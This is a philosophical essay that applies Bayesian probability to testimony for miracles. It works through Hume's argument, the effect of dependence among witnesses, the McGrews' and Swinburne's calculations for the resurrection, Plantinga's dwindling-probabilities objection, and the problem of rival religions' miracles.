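Suppose a newspaper that is right 99% of the time reports that ticket 297 won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. If the newspaper's errors are spread evenly over the other tickets, this case is the same as Millican's example of ticket 718. The chance that ticket 297 wins and the newspaper reports it is 0.00099, and the chance that the newspaper names ticket 297 by mistake is 0.00001. The report is therefore 99% credible, the same as the newspaper's usual accuracy. With a million tickets, the prior is a thousand times lower, but the newspaper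 is also a thousand times less likely to name ticket 297 by mistake. These changes cancel out and the report is still 99% credible, so Price is right about this case.

Now suppose the editor's brother holds ticket 297, and whenever the paper prints a wrong number, it prints his. The paper is as accurate as before. The chance of a true report is still 0.00099, but the chance of a false one has risen to 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999, so the report has only about a 9% chance of being true. Here the size of the lottery matters a lot. With a million tickets, the same report from the same paper would have only about one chance in 10,000 of being true.

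The likelihood ratio explains the difference. When the errors are spread evenly, the report is almost 99,000 times as probable if 297 won as if it lost. When every error names 297, the ratio is only 99. A reader who knows only how accurate the paper is can't tell which figure to use, because the ratio also depends on how likely the paper was to make this particular false report.

Earman suggests a more realistic kind of error, in which the paper swaps two digits or copies one of them wrongly. Such errors follow a pattern, but they can leave the report just as credible if they don't converge on the number reported. Suppose the paper's only errors are swaps of neighbouring digits. It could then print 297 by mistake only if the winner was 927 or 279, and a misprint of either would produce 297 only half the time. The chance of a false report of 297 is again 0.00001, and the report is 99% credible.

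Price saw that miracle stories might be more like the brother's ticket. He conceded that improbable events can affect "the principles of deceit in the human mind", so that some of them attract false reports. As Earman says, this is all Hume needs. A resurrection is less credible if people who are lying or mistaken are especially likely to report one, but not merely because it is rare.

The same distinction helps with a more recent argument against Christianity by the philosopher Larry Shapiro, which Bogardus describes in *Can We Believe in Miracles?*. Shapiro generously allows that witnesses like St Paul report miracles falsely only 0.1% of the time, but says resurrections are so much rarer that the reports are still almost certainly false. Bogardus replies by adapting an idea from Peter van Inwagen. If you write an odd sentence on your forehead in lipstick and look in the mirror, you should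 believe what you see, even though your eyes sometimes deceive you and nobody has ever had that sentence on their forehead before.

Bogardus infers that something can have a respectable prior even if it has never happened, because we know how it could easily come about, and adds that a believer may think the same about God raising Jesus. That may be right, but the lottery example suggests a simpler explanation of the lipstick case, one that helps the believer less. People sometimes misperceive things, but they almost never mistakenly see that exact sentence. The sentence's prior is tiny, but the chance of that false report is even smaller. To use the comparison, the believer would have to show that a false report of a resurrection was just as unlikely, and Shapiro's 0.1% is far too high for that.

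On Hume's behalf, Earman assigns a religious miracle a prior probability of 1 in 100 million. A believer who saw the miracle would almost certainly report it, so one believer's report makes it probable only if believers would falsely report such a thing on fewer than about one in 100 million occasions. After Hume's complaints about religious witnesses, hardly anyone will think they are that reliable. Earman finds this argument appealing but denies that probability theory forces anyone to accept it. The theory doesn't determine the numbers, and we have too little undisputed data about religious witnesses to estimate them from frequencies. Using his own numbers, Earman agrees with Hume that no actual testimony has made a religious miracle probable. Someone who reaches a different conclusion from different numbers hasn't broken any rule of probability, though they may still have judged the witnesses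 badly.

### One report against everyone else's experience

There is a standard way to reach a prior as low as Earman's 1 in 100 million. Price imagined a solid object with unknown faces that has landed the same way up a million times, and denied that it is certain to do so again. On Bayes's assumptions, after n results of one kind and none of any other, the chance of an exception next time is 1/(n + 2). So if we knew of 100 million people who had died and stayed dead, and knew nothing else about death, we should give the next person about one chance in 100 million of coming back. The sceptical writer Richard Carrier reports that Daniel Bonevac, a Christian philosopher, puts the prior of a resurrection at 1 in 10 billion. Carrier thinks this is much too high, because we know that the dead stay dead and also know the physics and biology that keep them dead. This is a fair point about natural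 resurrections, though a believer will say that it leaves out what God might do.

Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, raises a different problem with these calculations. They treat the ordinary cases as known facts, when we have only testimony for most of them. Imagine that many people have drawn balls from an urn, and all of them reported black balls until one person reported a white one. Palonen starts with no opinion about how common white balls are and assumes only that reports are at least 80% reliable. As reports of black balls accumulate, the probability that the one ball really was white settles at 50%, even though more such reports might seem to make it less believable.

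This happens because the reports of black balls are evidence both that white balls are rare and that witnesses rarely make mistakes, since otherwise somebody would have reported a white ball by now. After a million such reports, a white ball and a mistaken witness are both about one-in-a-million events, so when someone reports white, we have no reason to prefer either explanation.

This clever result counts against anyone who cites the uniform experience of mankind without asking how we know about it. But Palonen assumes that people are as likely to be wrong about a common event as about an uncommon one, and suspects that any other assumption would be biased. This seems fine for coloured balls, but when applied to miracles it ignores what both Hume and Price thought important. Millions of accurate reports of ordinary deaths come mostly from people who had no hope of a resurrection and nothing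 to gain by announcing one. We can learn little from them about how often a devoted follower of a dead prophet would mistakenly report a resurrection.

Palonen also considers cases where we know of some false reports of white balls. With three of them and a very large number of ordinary reports, the probability that the new report is true falls to about 20%. Palonen takes this to show that past false reports don't help Hume much. However, when the ordinary reports vastly outnumber the known false ones, the probability is close to 1/(k + 2), where k is the number of known false reports. It therefore falls to about 2% with fifty false reports and about 0.1% with a thousand. If Millican is right that people have reported a huge number of miracles and that none has survived scrutiny, then under Palonen's model the next lone report is very unlikely to be true.

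### Adding more witnesses

Many miracle stories have more than one witness. Suppose each witness would report the event with probability p if it happened and with probability q if it didn't. If the n witnesses are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^n

If p is even slightly greater than q, this product grows without limit as we add witnesses. Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, concluded in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses would make any miracle credible, provided its probability isn't zero.

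A few witnesses can be enough to overcome a very low prior. Suppose the odds against a miracle are 100 million to 1, and each witness is ten times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Even a poor witness, who would report a real miracle 90% of the time and an imaginary one 9% of the time, meets this standard. Eight such witnesses bring the odds to even, and a ninth makes them 10 to 1 that the miracle happened. If Hume meant that no amount of testimony could be enough, this refutes him.

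How much several reports can raise the probability of a miracle depends on whether they are independent. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we suppose that the event happened, one witness's report doesn't make another's any more or less likely, and the same holds once we suppose that it didn't happen. Independent reports can still agree, since people who saw the same event will naturally describe it in similar ways. The second condition is usually the harder one to meet. Even if there was no miracle, Anna's reporting one would make Ben more likely to report one too if he is her husband, or was standing beside her staring at the same strange cloud.

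### When the witnesses share a mistake

Carrier agrees with Bonevac that testimony could in principle establish a miracle, but he gives an example in which more witnesses add very little evidence. Suppose the cult leader David Koresh had told his followers that their salvation depended on saying that he regularly hit baseballs 500 feet. They would have said it, and many would have come to believe it. A hundred such reports would be hardly any better evidence than ten, because Koresh's order would explain them all.

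A common cause of error, such as this order, limits how much evidence any number of witnesses can provide. If there was no miracle, there might still be a 1 in 1,000 chance that an illusion, a shared expectation or a plot would make all nine witnesses report one. The chance of getting all their reports without a miracle would then be at least 1 in 1,000, and the same would be true of nine thousand witnesses subject to the same cause. The chance of getting the reports with a miracle can't be more than 1, so the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000.

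The table shows how quickly the ceiling takes effect. It assumes that every witness would be certain to report a real miracle, and that each would have a 1 in 10 chance of reporting one if there were no miracle and no common cause.

| Witnesses | Combined ratio if fully independent | Combined ratio with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 91 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
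| 4 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 6 | 1 million | 999 |
| 9 | 1 billion | just under 1,000 |

The odds of a miracle start at 1 to 100 million, and nine witnesses raise them only to about 1 to 100,000. In the earlier calculation, they reached 10 to 1 in favour. The difference comes from a risk of a common cause small enough for most of us to ignore in daily life. If there was no miracle, a common cause almost certainly explains why nine people agree, even though it was very unlikely to begin with, because nine separate mistakes would be much less likely still.

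The exact ceiling depends on the details. It is 2,000 if the common cause would produce all nine reports only half the time. Extra witnesses of the same kind won't raise it, but evidence that makes the common cause less likely would, such as learning that the witnesses had no chance to talk before they wrote down what they saw. For even odds in this example, the chance of a common cause would have to fall to about 1 in 100 million. We could also look for witnesses whom the same cause couldn't have affected. Three groups in different countries, each with a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake, could have a combined ratio approaching a billion. But anything that could have misled all three groups together would set a new ceiling.

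Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that this sort of problem is universal, and that even witnesses who haven't colluded lack the independence that Hume's critics need. This seems right, but it doesn't completely defend Hume's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed admits later in the article that testimony can overcome a low prior without independence, provided the value of each additional witness doesn't shrink towards nothing too quickly. In the table, it shrinks too quickly. The second witness multiplies the ratio by about 9, the third by 5.5, the fourth by 1.8 and the fifth by only 1.09. If each later witness multiplied it by 2 instead, the witnesses would be far from independent, but enough of them could still overcome any low prior. So we need to know how a particular group of witnesses might have gone wrong together, which we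 can't learn from the general fact that people influence one another.

### A factor of 10^44

The most ambitious attempt to calculate the strength of testimony for a miracle is Timothy and Lydia McGrew's *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), which concerns the resurrection of Jesus. The McGrews estimate how many times as probable three pieces of evidence are if Jesus rose as if he didn't. They give a factor of 100 to the report of the women who said they found the tomb empty and met Jesus alive. They give a factor of 1,000 to the testimony of each of thirteen men, the twelve apostles and Jesus's brother James, who were willing to die for it, for a combined factor of 10^39. The conversion of Paul, who had been persecuting Christians, adds another factor of 1,000. Multiplied together, these make 10^44.

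They reach each figure by looking for other explanations and finding them hopeless. Going to the wrong tomb might explain why the women found it empty, but not why they said they had met Jesus. A disciple would have had to hallucinate talking and eating with a dead man, at length and in detail, in a way that fitted what the people around him were doing. Paul's hallucination would have had to turn him from a persecutor into a missionary and blind him for several days.

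The McGrews claim only that the evidence strongly favours the resurrection. They don't offer a prior for it or claim to have shown that it is probable. A factor of 10^44 would overcome a prior of 10^-40 and leave the resurrection more than 99.99% likely, and they challenge sceptics to say whether their own prior is lower than about 10^-43, and why. Swinburne does calculate a final probability, which is about 97% according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*.

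The thirteen men contribute most of the total, so the argument depends on how independent their testimonies were. The men knew one another well and had plenty of time to talk. The McGrews quote the statistician William Kruskal's warning, "Do not multiply lightly", and admit that independence almost certainly fails here. But they argue that it fails in a way that strengthens their case, making 10^39 an underestimate.

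The argument starts from the danger the men were in. If you and I invent a story together and the authorities execute you for telling it, I am likely to drop it. So if the disciples were lying, each death should have made the others less willing to continue, and their persistence is even harder to explain than it would be for thirteen strangers. If they were telling the truth, they could encourage one another to stay firm. On this view, the disciples' influence on each other is a sign that they believed what they said.

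*Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) argues that we should count how long witnesses keep to their story as well as how many there are, and applies this to the disciples and to Hume's story of Queen Elizabeth. This is a good argument against the theory that the disciples were lying. If thirteen conspirators each had a 1 in 100 chance of confessing in any given year, they would have only about a 7% chance of all keeping quiet for twenty years. But people who are honestly mistaken have nothing to confess, and they can encourage each other and die for their beliefs as sincerely as people who are right.

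The McGrews reply that vague enthusiasm wouldn't have kept the witnesses testifying under threat of execution, and that only experiences exactly like meeting a living man would have. They then dismiss as negligible the probability that all thirteen had such experiences by mistake. But for their combined testimony to favor the resurrection by a factor of 10^39, the chance that some common cause would have led them all to testify without a resurrection must be no more than about 1 in 10^39, roughly the chance of tossing 130 heads in a row. It's hard to see how anyone could be so confident about the psychology of a small, grieving religious group in the first century.

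Suppose the McGrews' arguments do show that such a shared mistake had only one chance in a million, which would be difficult to establish. The testimony of the thirteen would then multiply the odds by at most a million. If the McGrews are right about the women and Paul, and if no common cause links them to the thirteen, all the testimony together could still multiply the odds by 10^11. That would be enough to turn a prior of one in a billion into odds of 100 to 1 in favour, but it would raise a prior of 10^-40 only to about 10^-29.

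The argument about independence continues. Brian Blais, a critic of the McGrews, has argued that even slight dependence sharply reduces the combined factor. He lets d be the chance that a single witness testifies, and α the degree of dependence, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. The chance that a second witness testifies, given that the first did, is then d + α(1 − d). In *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence*, Lydia McGrew (2025) replies that the mathematics is wrong and that Blais has confused the probability of the testimony with the probability that the witnesses are independent. But the formula equals (1 − α) × d + α × 1, which is exactly right if there is a chance α that the second witness is bound to agree with the first, and the two are otherwise independent. If each disciple had a 1 in 1,000 chance of testifying without a resurrection, and was certain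 to testify with one, then an α of just 1% reduces the second disciple's factor from 1,000 to about 91.

McGrew more plausibly objects that Blais uses the same α whether or not the miracle happened. Dependence can sometimes help a hypothesis. If there is a real apple in front of you and you see it, you can very probably touch it too, whereas if you are hallucinating, you may well see an apple and feel nothing. McGrew thinks the disciples' testimony is similar, because they said they had seen, heard and touched Jesus, often in groups, and those experiences are much more likely to occur together if he was there. This is a good reason to prefer varied testimony to repeated testimony. But the factor still has a ceiling, because it is limited by the α on the hypothesis that Jesus didn't rise, which remains above zero.

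It also matters how we know what the disciples said. The McGrews assume that the Gospels and Acts are generally reliable about ordinary matters and accurately record what the witnesses claimed, and they say we learn little from their calculation if this is false. In 2009 they also cited a survey by Gary Habermas as evidence that even sceptical historians accept much of this. In notes added in 2025, they withdrew their endorsement of that research, and they now highly doubt that most liberal and sceptical scholars would agree that the disciples gave the testimony traditionally attributed to them. They believe they can defend the Gospels without that consensus.

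Blais, in *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, objects that defenders of the argument first use evidence to support the Gospels' reliability and then hold that reliability fixed while arguing for something extremely unlikely. Than Christopoulos, one of those defenders, answers that the Gospels' reliability only establishes what the alleged eyewitnesses said, and that concluding they were right takes a further step. This removes the circularity, but a modern reader has only a few ancient books reporting that thirteen men testified, and she has to ask how likely those books were to exist if Jesus stayed dead. If there was even a one-in-a-million chance that Christians would have written such accounts anyway, through honest error, legend or both, the accounts can't favour the resurrection by more than a million to one, however many witnesses appear in them.

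## From a strange event to a true religion

Suppose the McGrews are right about the testimony, and Jesus rose from the dead. A person could accept this without becoming a Christian, though most people would assume it makes Christianity true. Pinchas Lapide (1922–97), an Israeli scholar and diplomat, came to believe in the resurrection and remained an Orthodox Jew.

Lapide had denied the resurrection for decades. According to First Things' *A Jewish Theology of Resurrection*, the disciples' behaviour changed his mind. A frightened group who had deserted their teacher became confident missionaries almost overnight, and Lapide thought no vision or hallucination could explain it. He also saw nothing un-Jewish in the idea of resurrection. Time's *Religion* reports that he pointed to six earlier accounts in Jewish tradition of God reviving the dead, so Jesus could be the seventh.

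But Lapide didn't accept that Jesus was the messiah of Israel, because the world is plainly still unredeemed. He also didn't accept that Jesus was God. He thought God had raised Jesus to bring pagans to the God of Israel. He borrowed this idea from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who thought that God allowed animal sacrifice as a concession to people who were used to it, and so led them away from idols. Mediterranean pagans already had myths about gods who died and rose, so God might have chosen to reach them through a real resurrection.

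Jews in West Germany called this outrageous, according to Time. Lapide also infers the event rather quickly from the disciples' conviction. But his position is consistent. He accepts the event claim and the cause claim, and even agrees with Christians that the agent was God, but he rejects the religion claim because of other evidence. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well the alternatives to Christianity explain the event.

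### Other explanations along the way

Anyone who argues from a report of a strange event to the truth of a religion has to address the possibility that the report is explained by lies, mistakes, unknown natural causes, or supernatural agents other than the religion's god. Even if God caused the event, he may have had reasons that don't depend on the religion being true.

The philosopher Dorothy Coleman argues that it is more reasonable to expect an unknown natural cause, because events that people once took for violations of natural law have often turned out not to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that no general principle settles this and that everything depends on the details. That seems right, since a disease that sometimes goes away on its own may have done so again, but it's hard to imagine an undiscovered natural process that would regrow a leg overnight.

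Theologians have long disagreed about whether only God can work miracles. Samuel Clarke thought that created spirits could work them too, but Hugh Farmer vigorously denied this in 1771. If Clarke is right, the possible causes of a miracle include angels and demons, and someone undecided between religions may also have to consider the beings particular to each religion. There are fewer possible causes to consider if Farmer is right.

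Believers themselves often argue that God can act without endorsing anyone's religion. McNabb and Blado do so when considering the objection that miracles also happen in anti-Catholic Protestant churches. They imagine Jerry, a devout Catholic who promises to help his daughter Sophia if she ever gets into financial trouble. Sophia becomes a Protestant, turns strongly against Catholicism, and loses her job. Jerry still keeps his promise and pays her loan instalments. In the same way, God might answer Protestants' prayers without agreeing with them about Catholicism.

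This is a sensible point, but a Protestant can say the same about cures at Catholic shrines, and a Muslim can say it about both. If God is generous to everyone, his help is little evidence of whose beliefs are correct. This explanation works less well for a marvel that someone announced in advance as proof of a particular doctrine, because God would know how people would interpret it.

### A calculation with three hypotheses

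To see how much these rivals matter, we can sort the possibilities into three groups. In the first, the religion is true. In the second, the religion is false, but another supernatural cause exists that could produce an event like this, such as a spirit or a God who doesn't endorse the religion. In the third, the religion is false and no such cause exists, and the reports come from error, fraud or an unknown natural cause.

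Suppose our undecided person starts by giving a 1% probability to the religion being true, 1% to another supernatural cause and 98% to neither. She thinks reports this good have a probability of 0.01 if the religion is true, 0.001 if there is another supernatural cause, and 0.00001 if there is neither.

In ten million situations like hers, the religion would be true in 100,000, and the reports would turn up in 1,000 of those. Another supernatural cause would be present in a further 100,000, and the reports would turn up in 100 of those. They would also turn up in 98 of the remaining 9.8 million. The religion is therefore true in 1,000 of the 1,198 situations with reports, or about 83%. So she should now think that a religion she considered very unlikely is probably true.

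Then she discovers a case against the religion. Perhaps its scripture describes at length a kingdom that archaeologists are confident never existed. She judges this evidence to be 1,000 times less likely if the religion is true than if either rival is. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she would be certain to find such evidence if the religion were false, and would find it one time in 1,000 if it were true. Then only one of the 1,000 situations in which the religion is true remains, along with all 100 for one rival and all 98 for the other. The religion is true in one of the remaining 199 situations, or about 0.5%, and each rival is true in about half.

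Now suppose she had initially given other supernatural causes only 0.01%, with the difference going to "neither". The reports would then turn up once because of another supernatural cause and about 99 times with neither, and they would raise the religion's probability to about 91%. The case against the religion would then leave one situation in which it is true, one with another supernatural cause and 99 with neither, so the probability of "neither" would be about 98%.

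| | Religion true | Other supernatural cause | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, at the start | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| After the reports | 83.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| After the case against the religion | 0.5% | 50.3% | 49.2% |
| Second version, at the start | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| After the reports | 90.9% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| After the case against the religion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |

### Where the lost probability goes

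The missing kingdom gives us no reason to think that the witnesses lied or that what they saw had a natural cause, so the case against the religion doesn't rebut the event. It makes one explanation of the reports much less probable, and the others gain in proportion to the probability they already had. In the first version, the two rivals were almost level before the case and still are after it. In the second, "neither" was ahead of the other supernatural cause by 99 to 1 and remains so.

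Two people can hear the same reports and the same case against a religion, agree that the religion is almost certainly false, and still disagree about what happened. One thinks there is about an even chance that something supernatural was involved, while the other is nearly sure that nothing was. Both calculated correctly, but they started with different views about what other supernatural agents there might be.

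The case can still make the event itself less probable indirectly. Suppose "neither" is split evenly between error or fraud and an unknown natural cause. In the second version, the probability that the event really happened would then fall from about 95% before she considered the case to about 51% afterwards. The witnesses are as honest and observant as before, but she has lost most of her reason to expect such an event.

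Better testimony might not help the religion much either. If cameras and doctors ruled out every error and natural cause, only the supernatural explanations would remain. In the first version, the religion would rise from 0.5% to just 1%, because the other supernatural explanations together would still be 100 times as likely. In the second version, it would rise to 50%. A believer facing a strong case against her religion may therefore gain more by arguing that no other agent would have done such a thing than by looking for more witnesses.

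A factor much smaller than 1,000 is also enough to undo the effect of the reports. In the first version, they put the religion ahead of its rivals by 1,000 to 198, so evidence about five times less likely if the religion is true than if one of its rivals is would bring the odds back to even. A fairly ordinary historical objection could be that strong.

I have assumed that the case fits both rivals equally well, which is plausible for a mistake about an ancient kingdom.

 

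If the objection were instead that a good God would not have made a world with so much suffering, it would also count against a kindly God who acts without endorsing the religion. Much of the second group would then become less probable along with the first, and the probability of "neither" would increase most.

### When the two bodies of evidence are connected

The calculation multiplied the likelihood of the reports by the likelihood of the case against the religion. The condition that applied to several witnesses applies here too. The two must be independent given each hypothesis H:

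P(reports and case given H) = P(reports given H) × P(case given H)

The reports and the case can still be connected overall, as they are here, because both are evidence about whether the religion is true.

Real cases often don't meet this condition. Suppose the case against the religion is proof that its founder forged the scripture, and the founder also recruited the witnesses. Someone who forges scripture might well coach witnesses too, so the forgery also counts against the event. If there was no supernatural cause, the reports could be 100 times as likely as she first thought. In the first version, the 98 situations with neither would become 9,800. The probability of "neither" would then rise from about half to about 99%, and the probability of the religion would fall to about 0.01%.

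A connection can also work in the religion's favour. If the same historical research showed that the founder's followers punished people for telling miracle stories, false reports would be less likely than she had assumed.

It's easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose she multiplied two objections, worth 20 and 50, to get her factor of 1,000, and then found that both relied on the same inscription. If the weaker objection adds nothing to the stronger one, the factor is only 50, and the religion's probability in the first version is about 9% instead of 0.5%. And if her starting figure of 1% already accounted for the missing kingdom, she should leave the probability at 83%.

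Believers can make the same mistake with a marvel. If thousands of people converted because they heard about it, their conversions mostly show that the reports were persuasive and add little evidence beyond the reports themselves.

### Raising a probability without making it high

A C-inductive argument like McNabb and Blado's has to raise the probability of its conclusion, but not above one half. It needs only this, where h is the hypothesis, e the evidence and k the background knowledge:

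P(e given h and k) > P(e given not-h and k)

The reports in the first version of the calculation pass this test even if the undecided person considers the case against the religion first. In that case, the reports raise the religion's probability from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200.

McNabb and Blado say that an overall verdict on Catholicism would have to consider all the relevant evidence. They give two reasons why an event like Fatima is more to be expected if Catholicism is true. First, the messages the children reported had distinctively Catholic content, such as praying the rosary. Second, a message from God favours a tradition when the figure who brings it is associated with that tradition. For example, if Martin Luther appeared with a message from God, many people would count it as evidence for Protestantism.

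They consider the objection that God may have been accommodating, knowing that Mary was the best messenger for reviving Christianity in Portugal whether or not Catholicism was true. They answer that this makes the hypothesis more complicated and therefore less probable to begin with. But the complication seems small. Anyone who wants people to understand a message will put it in terms they know, and Lapide thought God had done the same for the pagans.

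McNabb and Blado have a better reply to a rival explanation from Eastern Orthodoxy. Orthodox Christians also honour Mary, so they might expect her to appear. But if Orthodoxy is true, Catholicism is seriously wrong, and McNabb and Blado would expect Mary to have told people to leave it. This reply compares what each hypothesis would lead us to expect, though a God who adapts his message to his audience might have chosen not to teach Portuguese shepherds about the differences between churches.

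The philosopher Graham Oppy objects that probabilistic arguments are of no interest unless they use all the relevant evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would also rule out comparing likelihoods, which scientists do all the time. Someone deciding whether to become a Catholic can't stop at a C-inductive argument, but she needs to know how strong each piece of evidence is before she can combine the pieces.

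### Starting from the existence of God

So far, low priors have counted against the religion, but independent reasons to believe in God can raise them. Swinburne therefore begins his argument for the resurrection with natural theology, which looks for evidence of God in general features of the world without relying on revelation.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Swinburne gives God's existence a probability of 1/2 on the evidence of natural theology. Swinburne thinks that if God exists, it is as likely as not that God would become human to atone for our sins, share our suffering and show us how to live. That gives the incarnation a prior probability of 1/4.

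Swinburne then argues that we would recognise God incarnate as someone who lived a perfect life, taught great moral truths, showed that he believed himself to be God, taught that he was atoning for sin, and founded a church to continue his work. God would also confirm this with a "super-miracle", such as a resurrection. The evidence is that Jesus seems to fit this description and that no other prophet does. Swinburne gives this evidence a likelihood of 1/10 if God became incarnate and 1/1,000 if he didn't. It is therefore 100 times as likely if he did, so the prior odds of 1 to 3 become 100 to 3, a probability of about 97%.

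The prior makes a great difference here. Swinburne needs the evidence to multiply the odds by only 100, whereas the McGrews claimed a factor of 10^44. If the incarnation had a prior of one in a million, a factor of 100 would raise it to only about one in 10,000. By including Jesus's life and teaching, Swinburne also addresses why God would have raised this man in particular, which a resurrection alone would leave unexplained.

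Each number is open to challenge. The review points out that Swinburne mentions other good things God might do instead of becoming incarnate. If God had three equally good options, Swinburne's own principles would suggest a probability of 1/3. Swinburne also uses 1/2 for one particular theory of the incarnation, in which Jesus didn't have full access to his divine knowledge and powers. That theory can't be more probable than the incarnation in general, which it implies, so its probability should be lower unless the other theories have no chance of being true.

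The final probability stays above 50% if either of two assumptions changes, but not if both do. If the chance that God would become incarnate is 1/10 instead of 1/2, the probability falls from 97% to about 84%. If the likelihood of the misleading evidence is 1/100 instead of 1/1,000, it falls from 97% to about 77%. With both changes, it falls to about 34%.

Swinburne's low figure for misleading evidence depends largely on the premise that God wouldn't deceive humanity about something so important. Cavin and Colombetti (2014), in *Negative Natural Theology and the Sinlessness, Incarnation, and Resurrection of Jesus*, object that Christians and Muslims disagree about whether the resurrection happened, so God, if he exists, has already allowed a huge number of people to be wrong. Swinburne replies that this is only a disagreement. He rules out God producing strong but misleading evidence of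 his approval, or tacitly letting someone else manufacture it.

Cavin and Colombetti answer that this narrower premise doesn't exclude honest mistakes. If the disciples had hallucinations and sincerely misunderstood them, nobody set out to deceive anyone. This seems right, so Swinburne needs a separate argument that honest mistakes are very unlikely to have produced the evidence. But the narrower premise is still a problem for Lapide. On his view, God himself raised Jesus, knowing that Christians would worship a man as God. Lapide can say that God was making a concession, as with animal sacrifice, but Lapide then has to explain why a truthful God would make one that misled so many people.

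Cavin and Colombetti also accuse Swinburne of leaving out evidence. They say that God almost never raises the dead, and that even people who behave impeccably in public tend to sin in private, so Jesus probably did too and therefore wasn't God. These points seem weaker. A sign has to be unusual to attract attention, so God's general reluctance to raise the dead is little evidence of what he would do when he had a special reason to raise someone. Nor can we infer much from the failings of ordinary people about how God would behave if he became one of us.

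### Does the probability shrink at every step?

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, thinks that historical arguments like Swinburne's face a more general problem, which is that uncertainty adds up over several steps even though each step may be quite safe. Plantinga (2000) illustrates this with a party in *Why Necessary?*, a section of the book *Warranted Christian Belief*. You are 90% sure that Paul is there, and if he is, there's a 90% chance that Eleonore is too. The chance that she is there is therefore at least 81%. If Vonnie has an 80% chance of coming when Eleonore does, the chance that Vonnie is there is at least about 65%.

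The argument for Christianity has more steps. It claims that God exists, that he would make some kind of revelation, that Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines, that Jesus rose from the dead, that God endorsed Jesus's teachings by raising him, and that God protects from error a church that teaches the doctrines. Plantinga gives these steps what he considers generous probabilities, mostly around 0.8 or 0.9, and multiplies them to get about 0.35. Six steps at 0.84 each would give the same result.

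One of Swinburne's replies in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* (2004) is that a conclusion can be true even if a step in the argument for it is false. For example, Eleonore might come to the party without Paul, and God might have endorsed the church's teaching without endorsing every step that Plantinga lists. Plantinga acknowledges this when he says "at least", but the extra probability could be significant. This matters for many religious marvels, since Catholicism could be true even if nothing unusual happened at Fatima.

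Long arguments can also reach very probable conclusions. Suppose you take 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100, and all 90 are red. You might reasonably be 90% sure that the remaining ten are red too. That requires ten predictions to come true, but each is about 99% likely if the ones before it are true, so the probability that all ten are true is still about 90%.

Swinburne's most important reply is that Plantinga counts all the evidence at the start. If we add new evidence with each new claim, the probability can rise. In Swinburne's own calculation, God's existence starts at 1/2 and the incarnation at 1/4, but the historical evidence raises the incarnation to 97%, well above where God's existence started. According to Biola University's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga accepted an analysis along these lines and said that he had been objecting only to Swinburne's original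 formulation.

Part of Plantinga's objection still holds, because a more detailed claim can't be more probable than a less detailed one on the same evidence. If the incarnation is 97% probable, God's existence must be at least 97% probable too. So an undecided person can't assume that each step is as probable as the one before. If she is 95% sure that a healing happened, and 80% sure that, if it did, its cause was supernatural, she should be 76% sure that a supernatural healing happened. She would still need to ask which agent did it and what that agent meant by it.

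Plantinga also thinks a high probability isn't enough to justify believing a claim outright. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, he says, we should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. In *Rationality and public evidence*, Plantinga (2001) argues that Christians can have a source of knowledge other than public evidence, which he believes is the Holy Spirit. He compares this to a case in which the public evidence suggests you committed a crime, but you clearly remember being on a solitary hike miles away. You know you're innocent, even though nobody else has good reason to think so.

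This may explain how a believer could reasonably keep her faith when the historical arguments are weak. It helps someone less if she has had no such experience and is still deciding. Public evidence may be most of what she has to go on, and Plantinga agrees that arguments from it can move someone undecided closer to Christianity.

Even if she accepted Swinburne's 97%, she would still have to decide among Catholicism, Orthodoxy and Protestantism, because his idea of the church includes all three. If she were choosing only among those and found them equally credible, each would have a probability of about 32%.

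## Rival miracles and the tie between religions

For a miracle to settle her choice, it has to support one religion more strongly than other miracles support the rest, and there are a great many others. According to *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It*, a ninth-century writer could already catalogue Muhammad's miracles. Chinese Buddhists told of wonders worked by Guanyin, one of their holy figures, and Taoists answered with miracle stories of their own.

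Hume's last objection to testimony for miracles is that religions conflict. "In matters of religion, whatever is different is contrary", he writes, so the religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China can't all be well founded. He thinks a miracle is meant to establish the religion it belongs to, so a miracle that supports one religion counts indirectly against every other. Once a religion is discredited, he thinks its miracles are too. Testimony to a miracle in Rome therefore in effect contradicts testimony to one in Siam.

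Hume compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time. He also compares it to an ancient battle whose historians all gave the victory to their own side. Neither comparison fits very well, because only one army can have won the battle, but a cure in Rome and a cure in Siam could both have happened. The philosopher A. E. Taylor made this objection in 1927. The cures conflict only if each is supposed to show that its own religion is true.

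If a cure in Rome gives us no evidence about whether Roman religion is true, a cure in Siam can't count against the Roman cure, but the Roman cure can't help anyone choose a religion either. The more loosely believers tie other people's miracles to other people's doctrines, the harder it is for them to explain why their own miracles should be tied more closely to their own doctrines.

### Do religions exclude one another?

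The philosopher John Hick denied that religions really conflict. He compared them to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and call it a pillar, a snake or a ploughshare. The men quarrel, but each is partly right. Mackie thought Hume's argument had weakened because believers have become more polite about one another's faiths.

Bradley (2007), in *The Rivalry Between Religions*, rejects both replies. The blind men who call the elephant a pillar, a snake and a ploughshare contradict one another, and they are all wrong. Politeness doesn't make religious beliefs consistent either, since Christians say that Jesus was God while Jews and Muslims deny it. Bradley adds that Hick's theory that all religions glimpse one reality is itself a further view, which most believers reject.

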